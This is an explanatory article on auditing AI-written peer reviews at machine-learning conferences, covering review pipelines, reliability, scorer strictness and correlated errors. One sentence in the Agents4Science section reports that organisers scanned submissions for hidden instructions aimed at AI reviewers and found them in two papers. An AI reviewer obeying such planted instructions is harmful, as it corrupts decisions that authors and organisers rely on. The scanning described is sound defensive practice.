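# Auditing AI-Written Peer Reviews with the Methods Used to Study Human Reviewers

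## Blind review and conferences where AI writes the reviews

In peer review, researchers judge a piece of research before a journal or conference publishes it. In computer science, large annual conferences do much of this work. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, received around 40,000 papers in 2026, roughly twice as many as the year before, according to *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era* (Raffel, 2026).

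King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, list the usual complaints about human reviewers: they agree poorly with one another, favour certain authors and topics, miss major errors and face little accountability. Researchers have established these problems over some fifty years, largely by testing reviewers. Some conferences now have language models write reviews as well, and King and Worthington argue that these reviews already beat the best human ones. Even if they are right, a reviewer that helps decide what gets published needs testing, and the tests developed for human reviewers are the obvious place to start.

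### From submission to decision

The NeurIPS (2026) handbook for authors and reviewers describes a typical review process. Authors upload an anonymous PDF with up to nine pages of content. Everybody involved declares conflicts of interest, such as family ties, a supervisor or any co-author from the last three years, so that nobody judges a friend's work. Reviewers look through the submissions and bid on the ones they would like to read, and the organisers use the bids to match papers to reviewers. NeurIPS concedes that a few reviewers have bid deceptively in past years. Organisers can also reject a paper that breaks the rules on format or anonymity before anyone reviews it, which is called desk rejection.

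Each reviewer then writes a review report, a scored assessment of one paper. On the NeurIPS form, reviewers summarize the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses, and write a few questions for the authors. They also rate quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4, give an overall score from 1 to 6, and rate their confidence. An overall score of 4 means "borderline accept" and is for technically solid papers whose merits outweigh their defects. A 6 is for flawless papers with groundbreaking impact.

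The reports go to an area chair, a senior researcher who oversees the reviews of a group of papers and recommends decisions. In a first summary, the area chair tells the authors what might still change the outcome. Authors reply to each report in at most 10,000 characters, but may not revise the paper during this period. The authors, reviewers and area chair discuss the paper online, and the reviewers and area chair finish the discussion without the authors. The area chair then writes a recommendation and discusses it with a more senior colleague, who takes it to the programme chairs running the conference.

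Review scores are only advisory. NeurIPS tells area chairs not to focus on them too much and to consider the paper for themselves. An area chair may overrule unanimous reviewers, but must write a justification as thorough as a full review.

### Who knows whose name

In single-blind review, the reviewers know who the authors are, but the authors do not know who the reviewers are. This lets a junior researcher criticise a powerful one without fear of retaliation, but it does not stop the junior researcher from going easy on a famous name. Double-blind review hides the authors as well, so that reviewers judge the paper without considering the author's name, university or reputation. Under the rules of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which runs another of the large conferences, "neither reviewers nor authors should be able to identify each other" (AAAI, 2026).

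Blind review fairly often fails to hide who wrote a paper. Both NeurIPS and AAAI let authors post a preprint, a public draft with their names on it, while the anonymous version is under review. Both tell reviewers not to look for preprints, but neither disqualifies a reviewer who finds one by accident.

In double-blind review, there is little reason to hide which report an AI wrote, because nobody can retaliate by harming a language model's career. Hiding the authors' identities from the model still makes sense, because it may have learned from its training text which names and laboratories people admire. It might even have seen the preprint.

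### How much rests on the AI

Language models enter this process in several ways, and an auditor should care most about how much of the decision hangs on them.

A language model matters least to a review when it only polishes the text. A human reviewer reads the paper, forms a view, writes it down and has the model tidy the English. The result is an AI-assisted review, meaning a report by a human reviewer who used a language model for part of the work. Conferences differ on how much help they allow. ICML, also a large machine learning conference, let some of its 2026 reviewers use models in limited ways, but its *LLM Policy* barred them from asking a model for a paper's strengths and weaknesses, for an outline or for the whole report. NeurIPS planned an experiment that would randomly assign consenting reviewers, paper by paper, to work without a model, to use an official model freely, or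 to use it with structured guidance. Area chairs would then assess the reports without knowing which condition each came from.

The model's judgment matters more when a reviewer secretly submits its report as their own, because the area chair then believes the opinion comes from a human expert. Estimates of how often this happens vary widely. The AI-detection company Pangram examined 75,800 reports from the 2026 round of ICLR, a third machine learning conference, and classed 21% as fully AI-generated, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). A similar test classed nearly all the reports from ICLR 2022 as human-written, which suggests that false alarms are rare, though detectors do make mistakes.

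ICML's figures come from better checks on a narrower question. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports confirmed violations in 795 reports, about 1% of the total, from 506 reviewers who had promised not to use a model. A person verified every case, so this count is a minimum. In a later anonymous survey, described in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), 22.5% of responding reviewers under the ban said they had used a model anyway. That figure includes any use, however small, and only a minority of reviewers answered. The true share of wholly AI-written reports under the ban probably lies between the two percentages.

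When a conference places an official, labelled AI review beside the human ones, chairs know that a model wrote it and can ignore it. The model has the most influence when AI scores decide which papers go forward, because a paper with a low score is then rejected before any person has formed a view of it.

As a working definition, a semi-autonomous conference is a venue where AI reviewers' reports inform decisions and people keep some or all of the final say. An AI reviewer here is a language model, or a system built on one, that writes a whole review. Agents4Science 2025 and AAAI-26 met this definition by design. ICLR 2026 also met it, though unintentionally, if Pangram's count is even roughly right.

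### Agents4Science 2025

The *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (Agents4Science) was a one-day online conference in October 2025, run mainly by researchers at Stanford University. Most venues forbid AI authors, but Agents4Science required them and also used AI systems as first-round reviewers. The organisers, Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), describe the conference in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*.

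The organisers first tuned the AI reviewers on anonymised papers from ICLR 2022 and ICLR 2025, which already had human scores and decisions. They kept rewriting the models' instructions so that the models' scores would correlate better with the average human score. This is a sensible way to get plausible scores, but it complicates any later comparison with people, because the organisers chose instructions that made the models' scores resemble human judgement, including its faults.

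The conference received 315 submissions and desk-rejected 62 as incomplete. Three AI reviewers, built on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, each scored the remaining 253 papers from 1 to 6. All three used the same prompt, based on the NeurIPS 2025 guidelines. The 79 papers with an average score of 4.0 or more went on to the next stage. Because the cut-off applied to the average, one reviewer's high score could advance a paper that the other two scored low. The three did differ in strictness, meaning how high or low a reviewer scores papers in general.

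Human experts then reviewed the 79 papers under the same guidelines, without seeing the AI reports. The organisers weighed both sets of reviews and accepted 48 papers. Authors could not reply to the reviews because Agents4Science left that stage out to keep the process simple. One automatic check searched the web for every cited reference to catch invented ones, and a second scanned submissions for hidden instructions aimed at the AI reviewers. The second check found them in two papers, neither of which was accepted.

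AI scores alone eliminated 174 complete papers, more than two-thirds of the total. Keeping the AI reports from the experts was good practice because it made the human scores an independent check. But the experts reviewed only papers that the models had scored well, so their reviews cannot show whether the models rejected excellent work. An auditor would want experts to read a random sample of the 174 as well.

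### AAAI-26

AAAI's 2026 conference was far larger and gave the AI a much smaller role. It drew more than 30,000 submissions, of which 22,977 reached full review between August and November 2025. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), who built and ran the system, report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that each of those 22,977 papers received one clearly labelled AI report. The report contained no scores or recommendation and did not replace any human reviewer.

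Reviewing was double-blind and had two phases. In Phase 1, each paper got at least two human reports and one AI report. Senior committee members and area chairs could read all of them when deciding which papers to promote. Promoted papers received more human reports in Phase 2, and their authors could answer every report, including the AI one, before the final discussion and decision. If a paper was rejected in Phase 1, its authors saw the reports only with the decision, so a mistake in the AI report could have influenced a chair before anyone could point it out.

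Software first converted each paper's PDF into plain text with markup, and the model received both the PDF and the text. The model then looked for faults in five stages, covering the paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance, in that order. Each stage also received the results of the earlier ones. For evaluations and correctness, the model could run Python code to test calculations. For significance, it could search the web for earlier work, with instructions to cite only published papers from relevant venues. It then drafted a report, checked the draft for unsupported claims and inconsistencies with the paper, and revised it. The whole run took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper. OpenAI, a sponsor of the conference, donated the computing credits.

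Another automatic critic then checked the finished reports for problems such as ethical concerns or text that revealed the authors' identities, and a person inspected its critical judgements. The team had also checked the early output for the first 30% of papers before processing the rest. AAAI had said beforehand that human experts would review everything the model generated. The checks Biswas and colleagues describe seem narrower, unless one counts the reviewers and chairs who read the reports as part of their normal work. The team saved logs from every stage, which an outside auditor would need to trace a bad report to the step that produced it. It also surveyed participants and built a benchmark of papers with inserted faults.

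The procedure cannot show how much the AI reports influenced decisions. AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) says that humans make all decisions, and formally they did. But a chair with many papers to handle may rely on a long, fluent list of technical objections without noticing. To measure this influence, organisers would have to withhold the AI report from a random set of papers and compare the decisions.

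### Larger roles for the AI

AAAI is continuing its pilot for the 2027 conference. According to the call for papers, AAAI hides the AI report from human reviewers until they have filed their own, which keeps the human reports independent of it. The pilot also gives senior committee members AI-written summaries of the reviewers' discussions. People still make every decision, but they may have both the AI report and an AI summary when they do.

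The first International Conference on AI Scientists, ICAIS 2025, received 114 papers, 82 of them generated by AI systems. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AiraXiv*, report that three AI reviewers assessed each paper and one human expert made the final decision, accepting 42. At Agents4Science, by contrast, not every paper had a human decision, but at ICAIS that expert was each paper's only human reviewer. The AI reports came back in about ten hours on average, and authors could revise and resubmit while the conference was still taking papers. About a fifth of submissions were updated this way, and the new versions generally scored higher with the AI reviewers. The papers may have improved, but authors may also have learned what the AI reviewers score highly, and the AI scores can't separate the two effects. CAISc's *Conference For AI Scientists*, an online event announced for July 2026,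 is modeled on Agents4Science and has AI systems as primary authors and reviewers.

The most developed plan for a large conference is *Let Papers Flow*, a position paper posted in April 2026. It proposes an "autonomous review pipeline" in which machines make the first pass over every submission. They would check that submissions follow the rules, extract the main claims, look for missing comparisons, run the code and group near-duplicate papers. People would handle uncertain or disputed cases and keep the final say. The paper stresses that it is not proposing "a sovereign AI judge".

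They also work out when such a pipeline would pay. Suppose an ordinary review costs *h* hours of human time per paper, and a paper that the machine passes up to people costs *H* hours, which is more, because people now see only the hard cases. Let an hour of reviewer time be worth *w*, the machine's pass cost *c* per paper, and the machine's mistakes cost *F* per paper on average. The pipeline is cheaper as long as the share of papers passed up to people stays below

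(*hw* − *c* − *F*) / *Hw*

If *h* is 10 hours, *H* is 15, and both the machine and its mistakes cost nothing, a conference could send up to two-thirds of its papers to people and still save time. The cost of mistakes, *F*, covers both papers that the machine clears when a person should have looked and papers that it sends to people unnecessarily. *Let Papers Flow* points out that as reviewers' time grows scarcer and *w* rises, the limit approaches *h*/*H* and the machine's costs become negligible. That follows only if *F* stays fixed. But people also spend hours reading, building on and correcting wrongly cleared papers, so *F* should rise with *w*. Estimating *F* requires first measuring how often the machine is wrong.

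The most extreme proposal is Raffel's half-serious suggestion of a fully automatic journal, which would accept or reject AI-written papers within minutes for a small fee. Such a journal would fall outside the working definition because no person would be involved.

### What an audit measures

An audit is a planned test, run by someone other than the reviewer, that checks whether and how often reviews contain specified faults. These faults fall under a few terms from measurement theory, which a driving test can illustrate.

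Reliability is how closely repeated or parallel judgements of the same thing agree. If two examiners sit in the same car and only one passes the learner, the test has a reliability problem. Validity is how well a judgement measures what it should. A valid driving test passes people who go on to drive safely. Examiners can agree perfectly and still make invalid judgements, for instance if they all fail anyone who stalls the engine, which has little to do with safety. Bias is a systematic error tied to something that should not count, such as when an examiner passes more of the learners who arrive in expensive cars, even though they drive no better than the others.

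Researchers have audited human reviewers by planting errors in papers or by changing only the authors' names. A licensing agency could audit driving examiners in much the same way. It could send a trained driver to every test centre to make the same two mistakes, and count how many examiners write them down. It could also send the driver once in an old car and once in a new one, to see whether the car affects the result.

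These tests are often easier to run on an AI reviewer than on a human one, though the results may not mean the same thing. Human reviewers remember the papers they have read, and an editor who sends them an altered paper has to deceive them. An auditor can have a model score the same paper a hundred times, with no memory of earlier attempts, without wasting anyone's time.

Interpreting the results is harder. When two human reviewers agree, each has read the paper and formed their own judgment, so their agreement is some evidence that they are right. Copies of the same model would tend to agree whether or not they were right, so their agreement is much weaker evidence. The causes of a failure can also differ. A tired reviewer who skims the proofs and a model that misreads a table may miss the same error, but a longer deadline would help only the human reviewer.

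## Agreement between reviewers

Reviewers often disagree about the same paper. How much they disagree is hard to say, because researchers measure agreement with several statistics that can give very different results for the same scores.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest statistic is percentage agreement, the share of papers on which two judges reach the same verdict. It overstates the consistency of judges who reject most papers, since they will often agree by chance. Suppose two committees each accept 25% of submissions and agree on 75% of them. If they instead accepted papers independently and at random, at the same rate, they would both accept 6.25% (0.25 × 0.25) and both reject 56.25% (0.75 × 0.75), so they would still agree on 62.5%.

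Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this luck. If *A* is the observed agreement and *C* is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*)

For the two committees, κ = (0.75 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.33. Their 75% agreement is only a third of the way from the 62.5% expected by chance to perfect agreement.

Researchers usually measure agreement on scores with a correlation, which is high when papers that one reviewer scores well also score well with the other. Suppose one reviewer gives three papers 2, 3 and 4, and another gives them 4, 5 and 6. The correlation is 1, the maximum, even though they disagree on every paper's score. If a conference accepted papers scoring 4 or higher, the first reviewer would accept one paper and the second would accept all three.

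The intraclass correlation, or ICC, can count that gap as disagreement. It splits the variation in scores into a part *P* that comes from differences between papers, a part *S* that comes from differences in reviewers' strictness, and a remainder *E*:

ICC = *P* / (*P* + *S* + *E*)

In the example, *P* is 1, *S* is 2 and *E* is 0, so the ICC is 0.33. A second version of the statistic leaves out *S* and gives 1 for the same scores, so an ICC is hard to interpret without knowing which version it is.

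The right statistic depends on what a conference does with the scores. If it ranks papers and takes the top quarter, only the order matters, and a correlation is a fair check. If papers must reach a fixed score, the scores themselves have to agree. In *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), for example, five language models scored the same 2,000 ICLR papers. The average pair of models had a rank correlation of 0.60 but a kappa of only 0.28, even with a form of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses.

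### Two committees, the same papers

*A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* by Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010) is the standard source on journals, and King and Worthington cite it for the low agreement between human reviewers. This meta-analysis pools the results of 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average kappa was 0.17 and the average ICC was 0.34. Larger studies tended to find less agreement, so these averages may be too high.

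Most such studies compare individual reviewers. Authors care more about the final decision, which also depends on the other reviewers, the discussion and the area chair. The only direct way to test how consistent that decision is is to run the whole process twice, as NeurIPS did in 2014. Cortes and Lawrence, who chaired the conference that year, describe the experiment in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They split the reviewers into two committees at random and divided the area chairs by hand, so that each committee had the expertise it needed. They picked about 170 of the 1,678 submissions for both committees to review independently, and authors in the experiment had to respond to both. The conference accepted a paper if either committee did.

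Before the results came in, Cortes guessed that the committees would disagree on 25% of papers and Lawrence guessed 20%. The median guess on a public forecasting site was around 30%. The committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 26%.

NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) gives the counts needed to calculate kappa for both years.

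| | NeurIPS 2014 | NeurIPS 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Both committees rejected | 101 | 580 |
| Percentage agreement | 74% | 77% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 61% | 65% |
| Kappa | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Correlation of the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers, roughly as the forecasters had expected. The uproar was over the accepted papers, because in both years each committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Two committees choosing at random would have shared roughly a quarter of their acceptances, so the process was better than random selection, but by less than most authors had assumed.

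Cortes and Lawrence also estimated the sources of disagreement by splitting each score into the three parts used above for the ICC. They found *P* = 1.28, *S* = 0.24 and *E* = 1.27, so strictness explained only about 9% of the variation. After they corrected for strictness, about half of the remaining variation came from opinions particular to individual reviewers.

They take this figure of one half to be consistent with the correlation of 0.55 between the two committees. But the one half describes a single reviewer, whereas each committee's score was an average over at least three, which should cancel much of the private opinion. On their numbers, averages of three reviewers should correlate at 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3), or about 0.75, well above the observed 0.55. One likely reason for the gap is that reviewers on the same committee talk to each other. If they settle on a common view, that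 view enters the model as a property of the paper, although another committee might have settled on a different one.

Huang acknowledges the same weakness in a similar model of 134,912 ICLR reviews from 2017 to 2025. That model estimates that two imaginary ICLR committees would disagree on 20 to 25% of papers, with no reliable trend over the years. Huang checked the model against the 2021 experiment and found that it somewhat underestimated the disagreement. Huang says the two NeurIPS experiments are still the only ones that directly measure how often a second committee would decide differently.

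Single reviewers agree even less than committees do. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) looked at all 36,464 active ICLR 2027 submissions that had three public reviews. One reviewer's rating had a rank correlation of 0.20 with the average of the other two.

### Running the same AI reviewer again

An AI reviewer can agree with itself across repeated runs (repeatability), with other models, or with people. These three kinds of agreement are often confused, and a high figure for one is weak evidence of the others.

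Repeatability is the easiest form of agreement to measure. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports that a team led by Zongrui Yang at the University of Auckland had AI reviewers score 200 ICLR papers ten times each under identical conditions. GPT-6 Sol, the most consistent model, gave the same score in all ten runs for 56.5% of the papers. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna each did so for about a third.

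Voss presents the result as a failure at a reviewer's most basic task, which seems harsh because ten identical scores is a demanding standard. A model that gives its usual score 19 times out of 20 would meet it for only about 60% of papers. Depending on the model, all ten scores also stayed within one point of each other for 91.5 to 100% of papers. A one-point difference can still decide whether a paper at the cut-off is accepted, though it is harmless for papers far from it.

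In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) found that smaller models were less stable. They used 984 submissions to ACL Rolling Review, a shared reviewing system for conferences on language processing, where reviewers score papers from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. Four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, reviewed each paper three times with each of five prompts. The three scores were not identical in 40.5% of cases, and they were more than half a point apart in 22.1%. The rate of inconsistency ranged from 9% to 85%, depending on the model and prompt.

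Averages hide these changes in individual scores. The models' overall correlation with human scores barely moved between runs because the ups and downs cancelled out over hundreds of papers. In a separate test, Hatzel and colleagues had one of the models score unchanged papers repeatedly. After ten rounds, 28% of papers had a lower score than at the start and 27% had a higher one. Conference organizers who looked only at the averages would think the system was stable, even though more than half of the papers would have received a different score on another day.

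Conferences can't simply turn this variation off. A language model's temperature setting controls how much chance goes into the choice of each word, but *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) warns that results from commercial models may vary slightly even at a temperature of zero, because the companies update their services.

Averaging several runs helps a little. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, on abstracts alone. The model's repeated ratings had an ICC of only 0.42. Averaging two runs raised its correlation with the reference ranking from 0.40 to 0.46, and further runs added nothing. The model also rated nearly everything above the cut-off, and averaging could not correct this leniency.

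A model's grades can also be highly repeatable without distinguishing good work from bad. *Into the Unknown* (2026) used models to judge research produced by AI agents. GPT-6 Astra gave 86.5% of submissions the same overall grade in all four runs, compared with 57.7% for Claude Opus 5.5. On some of the stricter pass-or-fail decisions, Astra's runs agreed perfectly, partly because it failed every submission.

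### Strictness

When different AI reviewers score the same papers, much of their disagreement comes from how strict each one is. Bianchi and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.48 between pairs of the three AI reviewers at Agents4Science, so the models ranked the papers in a broadly similar order. But GPT-5's scores averaged 2.30, Claude Sonnet 4's averaged 3.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's averaged 4.23.

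Differences in strictness this large strongly affect which papers reach the average of 4.0 needed to go forward. A paper that each model rates one point above its own average gets 3.30 from GPT-5, 4.00 from Claude and 5.23 from Gemini. It would fail on GPT-5's score alone and pass easily on Gemini's, but its combined average is 4.18, so it goes forward. If the organisers had replaced GPT-5 with a second model as lenient as Gemini, every paper's average would have risen by about 0.64 points, and papers that had averaged 3.4 would also have passed.

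The organisers' prompt tuning could not have prevented this, because it aimed to raise the correlation with human scores, and a correlation stays the same if a model adds two points to every score.

Bianchi and colleagues also compared the models with the human experts who read the 79 papers that went forward. On a scale from 1 to 6, the average gap between a model's score and the expert's was 0.91 points for GPT-5, 1.09 for Claude and 2.73 for Gemini. Gemini's gap is very large, but some of it may come from how the papers were selected. GPT-5 scored papers so low that they often needed a high score from Gemini to reach 4.0, so the 79 probably include many that Gemini had overrated.

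The three models at Agents4Science are not unusual. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), one AI reviewer gave 150 papers an average score of 8.43 and another gave the same papers 3.95. Two models can also disagree on individual papers even when their averages match. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5 gave 276 finance papers average scores of 81.92 and 81.93, but GPT-5 scored 58% of the papers higher than GPT-4o did and 41% lower.

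A harsh human reviewer hurts only the few authors whose papers they review, and NeurIPS chairs have adjusted scores for this since at least 2005. When a harsh AI reviewer scores every paper, it affects all authors equally and doesn't change the ranking, but most submissions can be rejected if the conference uses a fixed cut-off score.

It can also do so without warning, because companies replace their models every few months. Guo had two versions of Claude Opus, released in February and September 2026, review 183 randomly chosen ICLR 2027 submissions on the conference's scale from 1 to 4. The older version gave 62% of them an accept score of 3 or 4, and the newer one gave 10% such a score. Ninety-five papers moved from accept to reject, and none moved the other way. On 60 random submissions, two Gemini models differed by about as much, accepting 68% and 15%.

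The two Opus versions still ranked papers in much the same order. On a further 57 submissions, their rankings correlated at 0.73, but kappa for their accept-or-reject verdicts works out at only 0.21. When Guo told both versions that about 30% of submissions are accepted, the gap between their acceptance rates widened, with the older version accepting 92% and the newer one 12%. When each version's own top 30% were counted as accepted instead, the versions agreed on about 46 of 56 papers, compared with 32 when Guo used their ratings unadjusted.

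Guo's next experiment suggests that the newer version was harsher partly because it listed more faults, most of them apparently real. Guo removed the scores from both versions' reviews and had each version rate both sets of criticisms. Switching from the older version's criticisms to the newer one's lowered the share of accepted papers by 35 percentage points, averaged over the two versions doing the rating. After the reviews were rewritten in neutral language, the newer ones listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper and the older ones 12. Another model checked these weaknesses against the papers and found that 83% of the newer version's and 87% of the older version's were supported. A conference can restore its usual acceptance rate by subtracting the average difference in scores, but it should not assume that the older, more lenient scores were correct.

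### How closely an AI reviewer can match people

Comparisons of AI and human scores have produced mixed results, partly because studies use different statistics. In Review Arcade, the best model had a correlation of 0.28 with human scores when averaged over all five prompts, slightly above the 0.26 between human reviewers of the same paper. The comparison favours the model, because Hatzel and colleagues matched each AI score with whichever human score was closest to it.

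Agreement looks worse when measured by the distance between scores. The best combination of model and prompt missed the average human score by 0.65 points, while giving every paper a 2.5 would have missed by 0.68. Human reviewers supposedly missed by only 0.25, but that figure is doubtful. For rejected papers it falls to 0.04, which is hard to believe on a scale with half-point steps when the reviewers' scores correlate at just 0.41. The calculation may have counted papers with a single reviewer as perfect agreement.

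Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026), in *PRAIB*, measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works for ordered ratings and any number of reviewers. Alpha among human reviewers was 0.34 at ICLR and 0.24 at NeurIPS. GPT-5's agreement with the human reviewers was slightly higher, at 0.36 and 0.26, while DeepSeek-V3's was lower, at 0.14 and 0.12.

Guo made the fairest comparison, by treating the model as a substitute for one of the three human reviewers. On 99 ICLR 2027 submissions, one human's rating correlated at 0.23 with the average of the other two, while Claude Opus 5.5's estimate of where the paper ranked correlated at 0.44. On 119 submissions, two GPT models correlated at about 0.31, compared with 0.14 for the human. The samples are small, and the margins of error for all three differences just include zero. Still, the newest models seem to predict two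 reviewers' average rating at least as well as a third reviewer does.

The human scores are so noisy that no AI reviewer could score much higher than 0.44, even though that looks poor for a system meant to help decide what gets published. Suppose that each human score consists of a part that all reviewers share and a private part that nobody else could predict. If two reviewers' scores correlate at *r*, the shared part makes up a fraction *r* of the variation. A model that reproduced the shared part perfectly would correlate at √*r* with a single reviewer's score. In Review Arcade, where *r* is 0.26, this maximum is 0.51. For the average of two ICLR 2027 reviewers, the same reasoning gives a maximum of roughly 0.5, so Claude Opus 5.5 was already fairly close to it.

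The ceiling also helps to interpret the common claim that a model agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. In Review Arcade, that level of agreement is a correlation of about 0.26, half the ceiling. Such a model is about as erratic as one more human reviewer. A model that reached the ceiling would have learned whatever human reviewers have in common, which could include prejudice as well as good judgement.

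### Whether more agreement is better

AI reviewers often agree with each other more than people do. The correlation between AI reviewers was 0.48 at Agents4Science and 0.60 in *Catalyst Papers*, compared with 0.20 between human reviewers at ICLR 2027. However, the papers were different, and correlations tend to rise when a batch contains both very good and very bad work. Greater consistency also doesn't by itself show that AI reviewers are better.

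Guo's results show that reviewers can agree often without being informative. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each gave a 2 to 23 of the same 24 papers, so they agreed on at least 22 of them (92%), far more than either pair of NeurIPS committees did. But scores that are almost all 2s give the area chair very little information. Astra also gave a 1 or a 2 to 18 of 20 prize-winning papers that it did not recognise.

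Agreement between reviewers proves little when they all apply the same rule, like driving examiners who all fail anyone for stalling. Low agreement is more informative, as Cortes and Lawrence point out, because two opposite verdicts on one paper can't both be correct.

Reviewers can also agree more without becoming more accurate. Yuxiang Wei and colleagues tested eight models on 1,404 past submissions to machine learning conferences, according to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026). When the models read each other's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings. A conference that let its AI reviewers read each other's reviews would see agreement rise and might mistake this for an improvement.

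Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, treat agreement among AI reviewers as a fault. They compared human and AI reviews from ICLR 2026 and found a "hivemind effect", in which AI reviewers agree so much that a paper gets fewer distinct perspectives. Cortes and Lawrence similarly worried that if every human committee made the same mistakes, a certain kind of paper might never get published. When committees make different mistakes, an unusual paper rejected by one conference has a chance at the next, but that chance shrinks if both conferences use the same model.

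Disagreement can also be useful, because reviewers know different things. A theorist may find a gap in a proof and give the paper a 2, while an engineer sees that the method works and gives it a 5. Both may be right about the part they understand, and an area chair learns more from these two reports than from two lukewarm reports that each give the paper a 4.

This is a good defence of disagreement between individual reports, but a weaker defence of disagreement between the NeurIPS committees. Each committee had several reviewers per paper, and the area chairs were divided so that both committees covered the subject matter. Even so, whether half of the accepted papers got in depended on which committee read them. An author whose paper was rejected by one committee but would have been accepted by the other gained nothing from the diversity of expertise.

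The defence fails when one model gives the same paper two different scores, since both runs have the same training and knowledge. Differences between models are more likely to be useful. In Guo's sample, Gemini 4 models reported mathematical or technical errors in 33 to 62% of their reviews and GPT models in 8 to 29%. Claude models from Opus 4.7 onwards commented on novelty in at least 46% of reviews, and the GPT and Gemini models in at most 21%. A conference that used one model from each company would probably get reviews that covered a wider range of problems.

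An auditor has to read the reasons as well as the scores to tell useful disagreement from noise. If two reports raise different faults and both are real, the area chair learns something from the disagreement. On one prize-winning ICML 2026 paper, four of Guo's models pointed out the same mismatch between the abstract and a later section, but they rated the paper 4, 4, 3 and 2.

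## Shared errors among reviewers

Conferences give each paper several reviewers so that one can catch what another misses. This works only if the reviewers miss different things. Suppose each reviewer has a 30% chance of missing a fatal flaw in a proof. If three reviewers err independently, all three miss it 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If they all learned the same mistaken rule from the same textbook, they may all miss it 30% of the time, as often as a single reviewer would.

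### The effective number of reviewers

Error correlation, *r*, measures how far two reviewers' mistakes go together. It is 0 if one reviewer's mistakes say nothing about the other's, and 1 if the two always err together. A panel of *k* reviewers is worth

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. To see why, suppose each reviewer's score misses a paper's true worth by an error with variance *V*. Averaging *n* independent scores cuts the variance to *V*/*n*. Averaging *k* correlated scores cuts it only to *V*(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*. Setting the two equal and solving for *n* gives the formula.

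With *r* = 0.5, three reviewers count as 1.5 independent reviewers, and ten count as 1.8. Adding more can never bring the count above 2, because the formula cannot exceed 1/*r*. Three reviewers with *r* = 0.25 already count as 2, so a conference can gain more from finding reviewers who make different errors than from adding more of the same kind.

If a conference runs one model three times on a paper and gets three identical reports, every measure of agreement is perfect, but *r* is 1, so the reports count as one. If the model misread a table, all three reports repeat the misreading. An area chair who treated them as separate opinions would become more confident in an objection based on that misreading without good reason. Real runs vary a little, but averaging them can't remove a mistake the model makes every time.

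### Why the correlation between scores is not enough

If *r* were the 0.48 score correlation that Bianchi and colleagues found at Agents4Science, the three AI reviewers there would count as about 1.5 independent reviewers. But scores also correlate when reviewers recognise the same good papers, as a conference wants them to.

Suppose that a fraction *Q* of the variation in scores reflects real quality, a fraction *B* comes from mistakes the reviewers share, and the rest, *E*, is private to each reviewer. The score correlation is *Q* + *B*, while the error correlation is *B* / (*B* + *E*). Very different panels can then produce the same 0.48:

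| Real quality (*Q*) | Shared mistakes (*B*) | Private error (*E*) | Error correlation | Three reviewers count as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0 | 0.52 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 1.5 |

To tell these panels apart, an auditor needs papers with known faults, such as errors the auditor inserted. The auditor can then record which reviewers missed each fault and check whether they tend to miss the same ones. Human scores are a poor substitute for known faults, because any mistake the human reviewers shared would be treated as correct.

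Correlations between reviewers' verdicts also need to be calculated separately for flawed and sound papers. Two perfect reviewers would reject every flawed paper and accept every sound one, so their verdicts would correlate perfectly even though neither made a mistake. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports this problem in repeated judgements by the same model. Two models' judgements seemed much more correlated than the other models' when the calculation mixed items with right and wrong answers, but the difference disappeared once the two groups were separated.

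### Herding in reviewers' discussions

Reviewers can come to share an error by influencing each other. To prevent this, conferences have reviewers write their reports before seeing anyone else's. The discussion afterwards could still produce herding, in which people follow the first speaker instead of their own judgement.

Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, tested for herding at ICML 2020. They chose 1,544 papers that looked borderline and had split scores. For a random 755 of them, they asked the most positive reviewer to open the discussion and later asked the most negative one to join. For the other 789, they reversed the order. Asking both reviewers in each group kept the participants similar, so the groups differed mainly in who spoke first. Neither reviewers nor area chairs knew about the experiment.

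The requests had the intended effect, with the most positive reviewer opening 53% of discussions in the first group and 9% in the second. Herding should have led to more acceptances in the first group, but the conference accepted 21% of those papers and 25% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval for the first group runs from 8 percentage points fewer acceptances than the second to 1 point more, so a favourable opening probably helps very little, if at all.

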